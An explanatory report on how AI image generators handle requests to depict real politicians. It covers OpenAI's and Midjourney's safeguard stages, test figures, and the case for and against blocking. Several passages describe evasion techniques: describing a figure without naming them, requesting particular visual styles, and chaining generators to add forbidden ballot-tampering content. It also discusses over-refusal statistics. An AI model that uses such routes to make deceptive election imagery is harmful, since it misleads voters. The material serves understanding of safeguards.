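# AI developers' rules on generating images of real political figures

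## What the rules cover and how an image generator applies them

An AI image generator makes or edits pictures from a written request, an uploaded picture or both. Some people use these generators to make pictures of real politicians, and developers, the companies that build and offer the generators, disagree about whether to allow this. They disagree mainly about photorealistic pictures, which a viewer could mistake for photographs of real events. Political figures here are real, identifiable candidates, office-holders and party leaders. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes 2026 as the second major election year since generative AI became widely available, after 2024.

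### From a request to a picture

Image generators commonly use one of two designs. A diffusion model starts from random visual noise and removes it in small steps, using the words of the request to guide each step, until a picture remains. An autoregressive model builds the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the request and the pieces before it. OpenAI's older DALL·E generators used diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the move to an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT. This model can also take one or more uploaded photographs and return an altered version.

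An image generator can draw a person's face from their name only if its training data linked that name to enough pictures. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many are enough. They had three versions of the generator Stable Diffusion make 1,000 portraits of each of 400 politicians, some with very few pictures in the training data and some with a great many. They then used face-recognition software to compare the portraits with the training photographs. The likeness jumped at about 234 training pictures in the two older versions and at 369 in the newer one. Celebrities needed more pictures, 364 in the older versions and 527 in the newer one, possibly because politicians more often appear alone in their photographs.

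These are old models, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that the numbers hold for others. The pattern still helps explain why generators draw some politicians more accurately than others. A president has thousands of captioned portraits online, while a county commissioner may have a dozen, so a generator given only the commissioner's name will probably draw a stranger. An uploaded photograph removes most of the protection that obscurity gives the commissioner, since the face no longer has to come from the training data.

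### Who, how and to what effect

A rule on images of real political figures can depend on who is shown, how they are shown, or how the image affects people who see it.

Rules on who may be depicted can be absolute or can depend on the wishes of the person shown. In March 2025 OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures in ChatGPT and offered an opt-out list for those who do not want to be depicted. For its video generator, Sora, the company chose an opt-in likeness rule, under which a person may appear only after giving consent. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes measures to block depictions of public figures except those who have registered their own likeness.

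Some rules concern the style of an image. Since October 2026, OpenAI has responded to requests for scenes of election interference, or for pictures that may discourage voting, with cartoon-like illustrations, to reduce the risk that someone mistakes an imagined scene for documentary evidence. It does this even when nobody in the scene is famous. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's models, combines identity and style in one filter category, "Celebrity", defined as a photorealistic representation of a celebrity, so a cartoon of a president falls outside it.

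Rules about an image's effect are harder for an image generator to apply. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid fake endorsements, deceptive synthetic media and campaign messages produced at scale. Software can often identify from the picture alone who is in it and whether it looks like a photograph, but whether it deceives anyone depends on the caption, the audience and where it appears. The same image can be a joke on a comedian's page, an illustration in a news story about AI fakes, or a hoax under an invented headline.

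### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a photorealistic picture of a named president shaking hands with a named rival, to use on a birthday card. The handshake never happened. A developer can intervene at eight points, from the request to after the picture is made. Few products use all eight, and the order varies.

In a product such as ChatGPT, the request first reaches a chat model, which can decline to pass it on (a *refusal by the chat model*). The model can use the whole conversation to judge the user's purpose, including any earlier talk of fooling voters. But it has no picture to examine, and for the birthday card it has only the user's word. Caution at this stage also increases over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the developer's own policy permits. When OpenAI tested its 2025 system on conversations that hired testers had written to break it, adding refusals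 by the chat model raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the share free of over-refusal from 94.1% to 85.6%. On requests modelled on everyday use, the second share fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%, so the added over-refusal mostly affects requests that resemble forbidden ones. A request for a president and a rival in an invented scene may well be one of these.

A *blocklist* is a list of names or words that causes the system to refuse or change any request whose text matches an entry. If the president's name is on it, the system treats a request for a birthday card the same way as a request for a hoax. If the user describes the president instead of naming them, nothing matches. This is a simple kind of evasion, which means getting a forbidden picture by putting the request in a form that the checks miss. Matching on names can also catch the wrong people. In *Imagen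 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on a Google forum, a programmer reported that Google's generator had rejected a plain portrait of a man with one of the most common names in English. Google Cloud assigns the error code from that rejection to its "Celebrity" category. A list of names or a trained classifier could have produced that result.

*Rewriting* changes the request and lets it continue. The chat model might replace both names with a generic phrase, so that the birthday card shows two statesmen nobody recognises. ChatGPT replaced names this way for an earlier generator, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Newer models can do something similar on their own. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI trained a slower "thinking" mode to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. On requests designed to produce violations, 6.7% of the pictures made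 in this mode broke the rules before any later checks, compared with 22.0% in the instant mode.

However, users can undo a generator's changes to a picture by uploading it to another generator. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, gives an example from tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute. The testers asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it showed ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots when asked. If Runway had refused, the testers would have had no picture to upload, and if it had produced a cartoon, few people would have taken it for evidence.

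A *prompt check* is software that evaluates a request before the generator makes a picture. Unlike a blocklist, it considers the whole request, so it can distinguish a handshake from a bribe between the same two people. It doesn't evaluate the resulting picture, which may be more or less damaging than the request suggests.

If the user uploads portraits of the two politicians, a *check on uploaded photos* applies. Its abilities depend on what the developer built it to detect. The classifier in OpenAI's 2025 system sorted uploads under three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, and photorealistic child. It could keep a child's photograph out of the editor, but it didn't distinguish politicians from other adults. By late 2026, OpenAI was analysing the uploaded picture and the written request together, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. That matters because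 a portrait and a request to put "this man" in handcuffs are each harmless alone but can be harmful in combination.

A filter that recognises faces still cannot tell from a photograph whether the person has consented. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, another forum post, a company building a video service on a Google model complained that the filter had stopped it from using an artist's photographs, although the company held a signed licence from the artist. A campaign that uploads its own candidate's portrait could have the same problem. Sora's opt-in rule avoids it by recording consent inside the product.

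The *output check* examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This is the only stage at which software can examine the actual face and how realistic the image is. The check catches famous people who appear in the picture even though the user never named them, and it works regardless of how the user phrased the request. It cannot account for a caption the user adds later.

According to OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0, the prompt check and the output check each catch violations that the other misses. The instant mode made 3,112 pictures from hostile requests, and an automated grader judged 685 of them to be violations. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of these violations and the output check 87.3%. Together they would have caught 96.1%, missing 27 pictures. Only the output check would have caught 129 of the violations, and only the prompt check would have caught another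 60.

Those results cover every kind of forbidden content, from gore to sexual images. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported political content separately. Forbidden political pictures got through on 0.35% of hostile requests with one new model and 0.71% with the other, compared with 1.06% with the previous version. These percentages fit one, two and three pictures out of roughly 280 requests, and OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference between them. They measure violations of OpenAI's own policy, which allows some pictures of politicians, so a permitted picture of a handshake would count as safe.

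After a picture passes the checks, the generator may attach a *provenance mark*, which is metadata or a watermark showing that AI made the picture. The mark can help someone who later wants to know where the picture came from, if the mark survives and they have a way to read it. It doesn't prevent anyone from making the picture.

The last step, *account suspension*, comes after the images have been made, when the developer can look across many requests at once. One image of a handshake with a politician could be for a birthday card, but four hundred, each with a different local candidate, look like a campaign operation, and no check on a single picture would reveal that. OpenAI says it restricts or terminates access when it identifies election abuse, though the pictures may already be circulating by then.

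All of this applies when the request passes through the developer's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion, and run it on their own computer. They then face none of the eight steps unless they choose to install them.

### Written policy, technical block and platform rule

A usage policy is the written rule on what users may make, and a technical block is software that stops a request or a picture. The software may not enforce everything in the policy, and it may also block things the policy doesn't mention. Users easily confuse the two because they can seldom tell from a refusal message which one is responsible.

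The written rules and the software's filters do not always match. Google Cloud's list of forbidden content covers sexual material, hate speech, harassment and similar categories, but not public figures. The table of filters below it includes a "Celebrity" filter, so the software can block a picture that the list does not forbid. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* reminds users that they have agreed to its Prohibited Use Policy and asks them to use discretion before publishing, which leaves part of the judgement to them even after the software has produced a picture. A filter documented for one product also may not apply in another. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, obtained pictures of Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky from Google's Nano Banana Pro and found no public policy under which Google would have blocked them.

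Enforcement can also vary within a single product. Ahmed writes that in the Brennan Center's first round of tests, the slower version of ChatGPT would produce a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labelling it as fictional, and refused to remove the watermark. The faster version removed it on request, although the same usage policy applied to both. By October 2026 OpenAI had fixed this, and the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo while the slower one refused.

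A chatbot's description of its own rules is weaker evidence than the written policy or a blocked request. In a Brennan Center test, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, replied that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities". That may be accurate, but a chatbot can misstate its rules, and only the written policy binds the user.

Social media platforms have separate rules, which govern posting. The developer sees the request and the finished picture but usually loses track of the picture once it is downloaded. The platform sees the caption, the account that posted the picture and how many people share it, but normally not the request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, accordingly wanted AI companies to test their tools against evasion before launch and social media companies to hire staff to counter AI-made election disinformation. OpenAI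 divides the work similarly, offering platforms its provenance marks as one signal for deciding which civic content to recommend. If the picture of the president's handshake reappears as proof of a secret deal, the platform is better placed to notice. By then, the developer can act only through the provenance mark and the user's account with the developer.

Developers have combined these instruments into three broad positions. Some block all images of real political figures, or at least of the most prominent ones, whatever the user intends. Others allow such images but forbid harmful uses, so a user may generate a picture of the president shaking the rival's hand, but not one made to deceive voters. Others set few limits and leave it mainly to users, platforms and the law to deal with harmful images.

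## The case for blocking real political figures

Some developers have refused to let their image generators depict real politicians, whatever the user wants the picture for. In 2024 this was the usual position among the largest companies. Neither OpenAI nor Google then allowed AI images of public figures, according to *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). OpenAI's block applied to its generator DALL·E 3 from October 2023, whether or not an election was near. Midjourney, a much smaller company, blocked images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on its generator in March 2024 and described the measure as temporary.

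### Why block the person and not the misuse

Supporters of a block argue that a fake photograph can be more persuasive than a written claim. A voter who reads that a candidate was friendly with a criminal may wonder who is making the accusation, but a picture of the two together seems to settle the matter. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of realistic image generators, uses the phrase "visual social proof" for the support that a staged meeting with a recognisable person lends to a claim about someone's reputation. Its examples include fabricated group portraits of the New York politician Zohran Mamdani and other public figures with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Reuters fact-checked these portraits, but fact-checkers can only start once a picture is circulating, and people who saw it may never see the correction. Viewers who worry about fakes may also dismiss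 genuine photographs.

The evidence on how widely such pictures spread is mixed. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* used detection software to analyze 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Highly realistic fabricated images were less common than other fakes but drew more engagement, as supporters of blocking would expect. However, harmful deepfakes received only 0.12% of all views. Engagement is also a poor measure of belief, because people share some pictures to mock them.

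The case is therefore strongest as a precaution. Most fakes have little effect, but one may do real damage in the last days of a campaign, and nobody can tell in advance which one. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2023. It had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of its previous generator, DALL·E 2, for disinformation, but thought the danger might grow sharply as pictures became more photorealistic. After the 2024 election, experts interviewed for PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* partly credited safeguards and new laws for how little harm AI had done. This judgement is hard to test, since nobody can rerun the election without the safeguards.

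When a request arrives, the developer also can't see the context in which the picture will be used or how people will distribute it, and OpenAI acknowledged that the risk from a misleading picture depends greatly on both. Users who intend to deceive have good reason to hide it. A picture made with harmless intentions can still mislead people. The 2023 pictures of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket fooled many people, yet a moderator who saw the request would probably have found nothing wrong with it, as it involved no crime, election or insult. A developer doesn't have to guess a user's intentions or a picture's effects if its rule concerns only who is in the picture.

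A rule against depicting real political figures is also harder to evade by changing the look of the picture, because it applies to the person in any style. The red-teamers OpenAI recruited to find weaknesses in DALL·E 3 sometimes got a refusal or an unconvincing picture when they asked for something misleading and photorealistic, but they found they could get around both problems by asking for particular visual styles. A grainy picture can be more believable than a sharp one, so a developer that forbids only realistic pictures has to decide what counts as realistic.

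OpenAI also cited "ethical questions around consent and misrepresentation", a reason that doesn't depend on deception. Even a clearly labelled fake can show someone doing something they would never have agreed to. This reason is weaker for politicians than for private people, because cartoonists have never needed a politician's permission to draw them.

Finally, a single rule for every politician keeps the developer out of party politics. David Holz, Midjourney's founder and chief executive, told users in March 2024, "I don't really care about political speech," and said he didn't want to spend all of his time trying to police it (O'Brien, 2024, *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*). Nover, in *Midjourney quiets down politics*, called the block "the easy way out" and took Holz's remarks to mean that the company did not want to judge which political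 speech was acceptable.

Blocking all pictures of a politician is easier than blocking only misleading ones, because moderators don't have to judge which pictures mislead. If Midjourney had allowed pictures of Trump and Biden but forbidden misleading ones, its moderators would have had to decide whether a picture of Trump in a jail cell was a lie, a wish or a comment on his criminal cases, and whether a picture of Biden in a hospital bed was any different. Supporters of both men would have compared the decisions. Midjourney's website listed 11 employees at the time, and its Discord group had more than 19 million members.

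### The standing block: DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3 made images only from written requests, and most users reached it through ChatGPT. Before release, OpenAI gave an early version to a small number of trial users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 of the resulting images, a little under 2.6%, contained public figures. Some of these figures appeared even though the user had not named anyone.

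OpenAI responded by adding safeguards at several stages. It had ChatGPT refuse some requests and added the names of specific public figures to a blocklist. If a request containing a name went ahead, ChatGPT rewrote it without the name. In two examples that OpenAI published, a named head of state on a beach holiday became an unnamed political leader on the same beach, and a famous basketball player dressed as a jockey became a professional basketball player. An output check then removed any finished image in which it detected a public figure.

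The output check was necessary because the other measures all work on words. Red-teamers had found that they could get an image of a recognisable public figure with words that suggested the person without naming them. The captions and photographs a generator trains on connect a president's face not only with a name but also with an office, a flag, a hairstyle and a type of suit, so enough of these together can produce the face. The early version sometimes drew a real celebrity when a user had asked only for a famous member of some profession.

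Replacing a public figure's name with a description could still produce an image of that person. When ChatGPT removed Nelson Mandela's name from a request, the new description kept his age, race, profession and how respected he was. Few people fit that description, and OpenAI used it as one of its examples of public figures appearing without an explicit request.

A longer blocklist would have helped little. Most words that suggest a politician are ordinary, and blocking them all would have stopped many innocent requests. Judging the user's purpose wouldn't have been enough either, because some users received a picture of a public figure without wanting one.

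### What OpenAI's tests could establish

In one of two tests of the block, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 requests for images of public figures and gave them to both the early version and the release version, with their safeguards switched on. Software found the faces in the resulting images, GPT-4 identified them, and people reviewed the identifications. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's images and in none of the release version's.

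The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but zero failures in 500 requests doesn't mean the true failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.6%, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 requests would be about 5% (0.994^500). The result makes a true rate above roughly 0.6% unlikely but doesn't rule out any lower rate. This limit is per request. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 requests produced a picture, and if the system refused many of them, the failure rate among the pictures it did make could be higher.

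A rate of that size matters when many people request images. OpenAI later estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of leading politicians in the month before the 2024 US election. If another 0.5% of that number had slipped through, which the test cannot rule out, users would have obtained about 1,250 images. The refusals are evidence of demand, but not of how many users meant harm.

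The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. GPT-4 had written those requests, and they asked for public figures explicitly, which made them the easiest for a blocklist and a rewriting step to catch. For the second test, OpenAI used 500 requests from the trial users, chosen because earlier results suggested they were likely to produce public figures. These were less explicit and closer to real use.

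ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the 500 requests, and the image system, including its output check, stopped another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced an image of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced images of no known person. Since 0.7% of 500 is three and a half requests, OpenAI may have counted images or used a slightly different total. With so few failures, the true failure rate could be between roughly 0.2% and 2%.

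These results look different when the refusals are excluded. The system let about 37% of the requests through to a finished picture, and roughly one in fifty of those pictures showed a public figure. Most of the protection came from blocking the request or the picture altogether. Some of the refused users may not have been asking for a politician, since OpenAI chose the requests based on what they were likely to produce. It didn't report how many of the refusals were mistakes.

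The refusals were also split fairly evenly between the two stages, which supports OpenAI's decision to use both. Without the image system's refusals (29.0%), many more pictures of public figures might have reached users. OpenAI didn't publish results without the output check, so the check's separate contribution is unknown.

### The election-time block: Midjourney

Midjourney had rules about politics well before it blocked the two candidates. For *AI generated images on Midjourney show Donald Trump as president* (2024), a Slate reporter checked archived copies of its guidelines and found that from June 2023 they forbade users to make images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election. Midjourney had also begun to stop particular scenes. In April 2023, the writer Boucher (2023) used it to make many pictures of Trump in a violent courtroom scene. By July, the same request brought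 up a warning, as did a request for Biden as a hospital patient.

Neither approach worked well, because software cannot determine from a request whether the user is working for a campaign, and a filter for violent or medical scenes misses whatever its designers didn't think of. In early March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that Midjourney had produced election disinformation in 65% of its test runs, compared with 41% across all four generators tested. Midjourney was also the only maker of a leading image generator that had not joined a voluntary industry agreement, made that February, to combat deceptive election deepfakes.

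Holz had been considering a broader block for some weeks. Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season* reports that in February he told users he too made pictures of Trump and knew the appeal, but thought it "probably better to just not". Boucher quotes Holz's remarks to Bloomberg that the company was close to banning such pictures for the next 12 months. On 13 March he told users that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit". Associated Press journalists then asked Midjourney for an image of a friendly handshake between Biden and Trump and received a warning. Their second attempt set off an abuse alert.

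According to O'Brien, Holz presented the block as a temporary way to make abuse harder. He admitted that "this moderation stuff is kind of hard" and gave no details of the policy. He didn't cite the critical report or the industry agreement as reasons, although the timing suggests that outside pressure played some part. A refusal message that users saw that summer instead attributed the block to a vote by the Midjourney community, although the company's guidelines say that its decision-making "is not a democracy".

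The block replaced a judgment about intent with a check for names. Software can easily find Biden's name, but it can't tell whether a picture of him is meant to influence the election.

Critics doubted that the ban would achieve much. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert whom Boucher also quotes from Bloomberg, warned against pretending that it would solve the "much, much larger problem" of political disinformation, since people would always find ways around such safeguards. Holz partly agreed, saying that people determined to make deepfakes would find alternatives that they could tune to a specific person and that would "work better than our systems".

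Supporters of blocking reply that most people who make fakes are not so determined. Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said Midjourney had been "almost unique" in both allowing images of the candidates and making them convincing. If the most convincing of the easy tools blocks such images, a casual user may give up or settle for a worse picture. This argument depends on the block stopping casual users, but the center's *AI election misinformation* (June 2024) reported misleading pictures of Biden and Trump in half of its tests.

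It is unclear when or whether the block ended. The 12 months that Holz mentioned in February would have run into early 2025, but the phrase "election season" in the refusal message suggests an end in November 2024. Midjourney doesn't appear to have announced anything at either point. Holz had said before the block began that the company would "probably just hammer it and not say anything", and it may also have lifted the block without saying so.

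*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) provides a little evidence. Researchers asked 50 popular image systems, including Midjourney, for a fake photograph of Trump in a fast-food restaurant, and only a few refused. Most popular systems would therefore draw him by the time the study appeared in March 2025, but the low number of refusals doesn't establish that Midjourney was one of them.

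In mid-2026 Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* still forbade images made for political campaigns or to influence an election, without naming any politician. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same rule on its page *Midjourney Community Guidelines* on 11 September 2026. According to the guidelines, Midjourney blocks some requests automatically, but a request may break the rules even if the software accepts it. A campaign that makes its posters with Midjourney is therefore breaking the rules even if the software now accepts every candidate's name.

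### Who goes on the list

Someone has to choose which names to block, and in 2023 Boucher asked who made this choice at Midjourney and on what criteria. As far as he could tell, the only political figure it had previously blocked was China's leader, Xi Jinping. That decision had more to do with the Chinese government's sensitivities than with any risk to voters. Holz defended it in 2022, writing "We just want to minimize drama." He said that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay" and that access to the tool for people there mattered more than other users' satire.

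The 2024 block had a better claim to fairness, since it covered the expected nominee of each main party. But the refusal message named only Trump and Biden, which left out running mates, independent candidates and hundreds of people standing for Congress. When Biden withdrew in July and Kamala Harris took his place, the company would have needed to add her to keep the block even-handed. The same rule can also affect candidates differently. Trump posted AI-generated images on his own social network during the campaign, and a candidate who uses such images has more to lose from a block than one who doesn't.

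A standing block on images of all real people avoids much of this objection. OpenAI's rule for DALL·E covered real people in general, "including candidates", so no party could complain that it protected only the other side. But the problem returns when a developer enforces the rule. OpenAI's blocklist contained specific public figures, and an output check that identifies people works only for those it has been equipped to recognise. Such a system protects a president better than a candidate for county commissioner, although the written rule treats them alike.

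This gap mattered less in 2023 than it does now. DALL·E 3 worked from text alone, so those missing from the list were mostly too obscure for it to depict. For a generator that accepts uploaded photographs, a complete list would have to include every candidate for every office. A developer could instead refuse to edit photographs of any real adult, but then users could not edit pictures of themselves.

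A developer can wait for complaints instead of listing blocked figures in advance. OpenAI did something like this with historical figures in Sora, its video generator. Michigan Public (2025) reported that users could at first make videos of John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others without anyone's explicit consent. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made disrespectful ones. Complaints help a developer find harmful uses, but relying on them favours people whose families or staff watch for such videos. A candidate for local office may have neither the staff to find them nor the time to get them blocked before polling day.

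### What happens to satire

Blocking images of a real person stops jokes as well as hoaxes. In one of OpenAI's own examples, ChatGPT removed a basketball star's name from a request for a painting of him riding in a horse race, which nobody would mistake for a news photograph. Removing a politician's name usually ruins the joke, because a picture of an unnamed political leader makes fun of nobody in particular.

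Boucher objected that disrespect towards someone seeking the highest office is not in itself a harm, and that an automated filter cannot make the informed judgement that satire requires. Midjourney's written rules cover much more than deception. In mid-2026 they still prohibited "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", which describes a good deal of political cartooning.

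One reply is that satirists can draw, edit photographs by hand or use a different generator, and that Midjourney has no duty to serve them. Holz said that political speech was not the purpose of his product. But people who want to deceive have the same alternatives, and if a small obstacle deters casual hoaxers, it will deter casual satirists too. Supporters of blocking therefore have to believe that the hoaxes it prevents matter more than the jokes it prevents, which can't be judged from the number of refused requests.

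A satirist may publish a picture of a politician under a heading that makes the satire clear, but someone else may copy the picture without the heading, and the developer can't prevent that. This is a good argument for blocking photorealistic pictures of politicians. It does little to justify blocking paintings and cartoons, which few viewers would take for evidence but which a ban on a politician's name also blocks.

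Limiting the block to an election, as Midjourney said it would, blocks less satire overall but does so when people have most reason to make fun of candidates. OpenAI dropped its general block for still images in March 2025, but that October its video app still largely kept out public figures who had not opted in. When CJR asked about the difference, OpenAI pointed to its earlier statement that "hyperrealistic video and audio raises important concerns around likeness, misuse, and deception".

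## The case for allowing political figures and forbidding harmful uses

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT and dropped the general block on public figures that it had built for DALL·E 3. Users could now request images of any adult politician by name. OpenAI replaced the block with limits on what such images may show and an opt-out list.

### What changed in March 2025

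OpenAI gave adult public figures "the same safeguards" as anyone whose photograph a user uploaded for editing. It forbade a sexual picture of a senator on the same ground as one of the user's neighbour, but allowed a picture of the senator feeding ducks. It also banned hateful imagery, instructions for illicit activities and photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18. The company hoped the change would help educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

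Some of these limits depended on context. OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional scenes but tried to block photorealistic graphic violence. It would probably have allowed a cartoon of a party leader as a losing gladiator, but not a photorealistic picture of the same leader lying shot in the street. It also allowed hate symbols in critical or educational images but not in images that praised extremists.

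The limits OpenAI named do not include deception, though it also mentioned unspecified "other areas". A photorealistic picture of a senator accepting an envelope of cash contains no gore, nudity or hate symbol, so to forbid it OpenAI had to rely mainly on its usage policy, which applies to every ChatGPT user.

The change fitted a wider shift at OpenAI. In February 2025, the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had endorsed "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* also pointed to two other possible motives, competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 put almost no restrictions on images, and political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". Both may well have influenced the decision, but neither affects whether the public argument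 for it is sound.

### Jang's argument

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, makes that argument in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), an essay she wrote in the week of the launch.

The first argument for allowing political figures and forbidding harmful uses is that staff at an AI company, as Jang wrote, "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. After each launch, they discovered uses they had never imagined, including some that seemed obvious in hindsight, so their guesses about what is worth making are a poor basis for a ban.

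A rule against harmful uses is harder to apply than a ban on political figures, because staff have to decide which uses are harmful. Midjourney blocked Trump and Biden partly to avoid such decisions. Jang's answer was to separate harm from distaste. OpenAI's earlier rules had led the model to refuse to make a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. Staff now asked themselves whether their discomfort reflected a real danger or only their own preferences. This test is useful for political satire, since an employee who merely dislikes a joke about a president has no ground for refusing it.

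OpenAI did not apply the principle everywhere. In the same launch, it refused all requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, whether or not the picture would hurt the artist. It called this a conservative approach while it learned how people used the generator. The same reasoning would have justified keeping the block on politicians for a few more months. Jang's first step therefore supports a presumption in the user's favour, which OpenAI was willing to set aside when it saw enough reason.

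Jang next argued that everyday uses matter. People inside the company would ask whether the world needed better memes when the same memes could hurt someone. Jang thought the question was flawed because people should not have to justify small pleasures against a hypothetical worst case.

If one in a thousand of the 250,000 requests for leading politicians refused before the 2024 election was meant to deceive, the block stopped 250 attempted hoaxes and 249,750 other requests. Nobody knows the real proportion, and one hoax can matter more than one harmless request, since a successful hoax can reach millions of people and a birthday card reaches one. Jang is right that the harmless requests should count for something, but they don't necessarily outweigh the hoaxes. Many of the harmless requests would also have worked as cartoons, so the value of everyday use is a better argument for allowing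 images of politicians in general than for allowing photorealistic ones.

The third step in the argument is that refusals cause losses nobody sees. When a developer refuses a request, the joke or lesson that would have resulted is never made, and no one complains about its absence. Jang mentioned the phrase "invisible graveyards" but found it too morbid for the purpose. It comes from debates about drug approval and refers to patients who die while a regulator delays a useful drug.

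Both allowing and blocking pictures of politicians can cause harm that goes unnoticed. A voter who believes a forged picture may never learn that it was forged, and so never complains. But the change of policy made one of these harms, the refusal of harmless requests, measurable. Under DALL·E 3's block, refusing a harmless picture of a politician was correct by definition, so no test could record it as an error. Once the policy permits the picture, the developer can count a refusal as over-refusal. OpenAI measured over-refusal by category. On 1,266 conversations in which hired testers tried to obtain violent, abusive or hateful pictures, adding refusals by the chat model raised the share of safe results from 91.4% to 95.2% but cut the share free of over-refusal from 91.7% to 79.5%. A developer that had banned the whole category would not have detected this large increase in over-refusal.

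Finally, Jang objected to ruling on who is "important enough" to protect, which any blocklist requires. Jang wanted rules that apply equally regardless of status, so OpenAI let people decide for themselves whether to be protected.

A supporter of blocking can reply that an opt-out list misses part of the block's purpose. OpenAI blocked politicians partly to protect the people who see the images, and those people have no say in whether a politician opts out. A fabricated photograph of a candidate carrying a child out of a flood misleads voters as much as one of the candidate taking a bribe, but the candidate has no reason to object to it. Because an opt-out list only gives politicians control over their own faces, rules on deception have to protect voters from flattering fakes.

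### The wording now in force

OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. The changelog for that version covers model training, minors, high-stakes decisions and national security, and lists no change to the rules on likeness or elections.

OpenAI forbids "use of someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice, without their consent" only where this happens "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An oil painting of a president needs no consent, because nobody would mistake it for a record of an event. This rule also allows a campaign to make a photorealistic picture of its own consenting candidate, even if the picture might fool voters. Because of the word "could", an image can break the rule without having fooled anyone. Read strictly, the rule would cover most photorealistic pictures of politicians who haven't consented, which would restore much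 of the old block as a written rule. OpenAI evidently doesn't read it that way, since its software produces pictures of politicians who never consented.

OpenAI's rule on deception only lists "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The policy also forbids defamation and harassment, either of which could cover the image of the senator with the envelope. OpenAI doesn't define these words for pictures, so whoever enforces the rules has to work out what the user intended.

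OpenAI forbids "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", where demobilization means discouraging people from voting. Its help page defines campaigning as making or distributing messages, including pictures, at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule applies to all users, including those with no link to a campaign. A volunteer who asks for one poster is probably within the rules, but one who sets up a system to make a different poster for every neighbourhood is breaking them, even if a person checks each poster before it goes out. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "at scale".

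OpenAI's restriction on electioneering applies even to honest advertisements if they are made at scale. The company argues that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. So although it lets users depict politicians, it is stricter about electioneering than a rule against harmful deception would require.

Users who lose access for breaking the policy can appeal. The policy also forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Taken literally, this would bar a journalist from checking whether ChatGPT will forge a picture of a candidate, though such tests are one of the few ways outsiders can learn whether the rules work.

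OpenAI had enforced its rules on impersonation and campaigning before it allowed pictures of politicians. In January 2024 it removed the account of a developer whose chatbot impersonated Dean Phillips, a congressman then running for president. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*, this was OpenAI's first action over what it believed was misuse of its tools in a political campaign. A public chatbot with a congressman's name on it is much easier to find than one user making a single forged photograph.

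The usage policies set out what people may do with OpenAI's products. A separate document, the Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave, including the chat model that first receives a request for a picture. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, protect people's ability to make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

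The value of honesty is less relevant to fake images of politicians than its name suggests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A user who requests a picture of a fake handshake knows that it is fake, so the model has not lied to anyone. Harm minimization covers the voters who might later see the picture, because it requires the model to account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions. A rule about harmful purposes also depends on how the model interprets what a user wants, and a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how earlier conversation should inform that interpretation.

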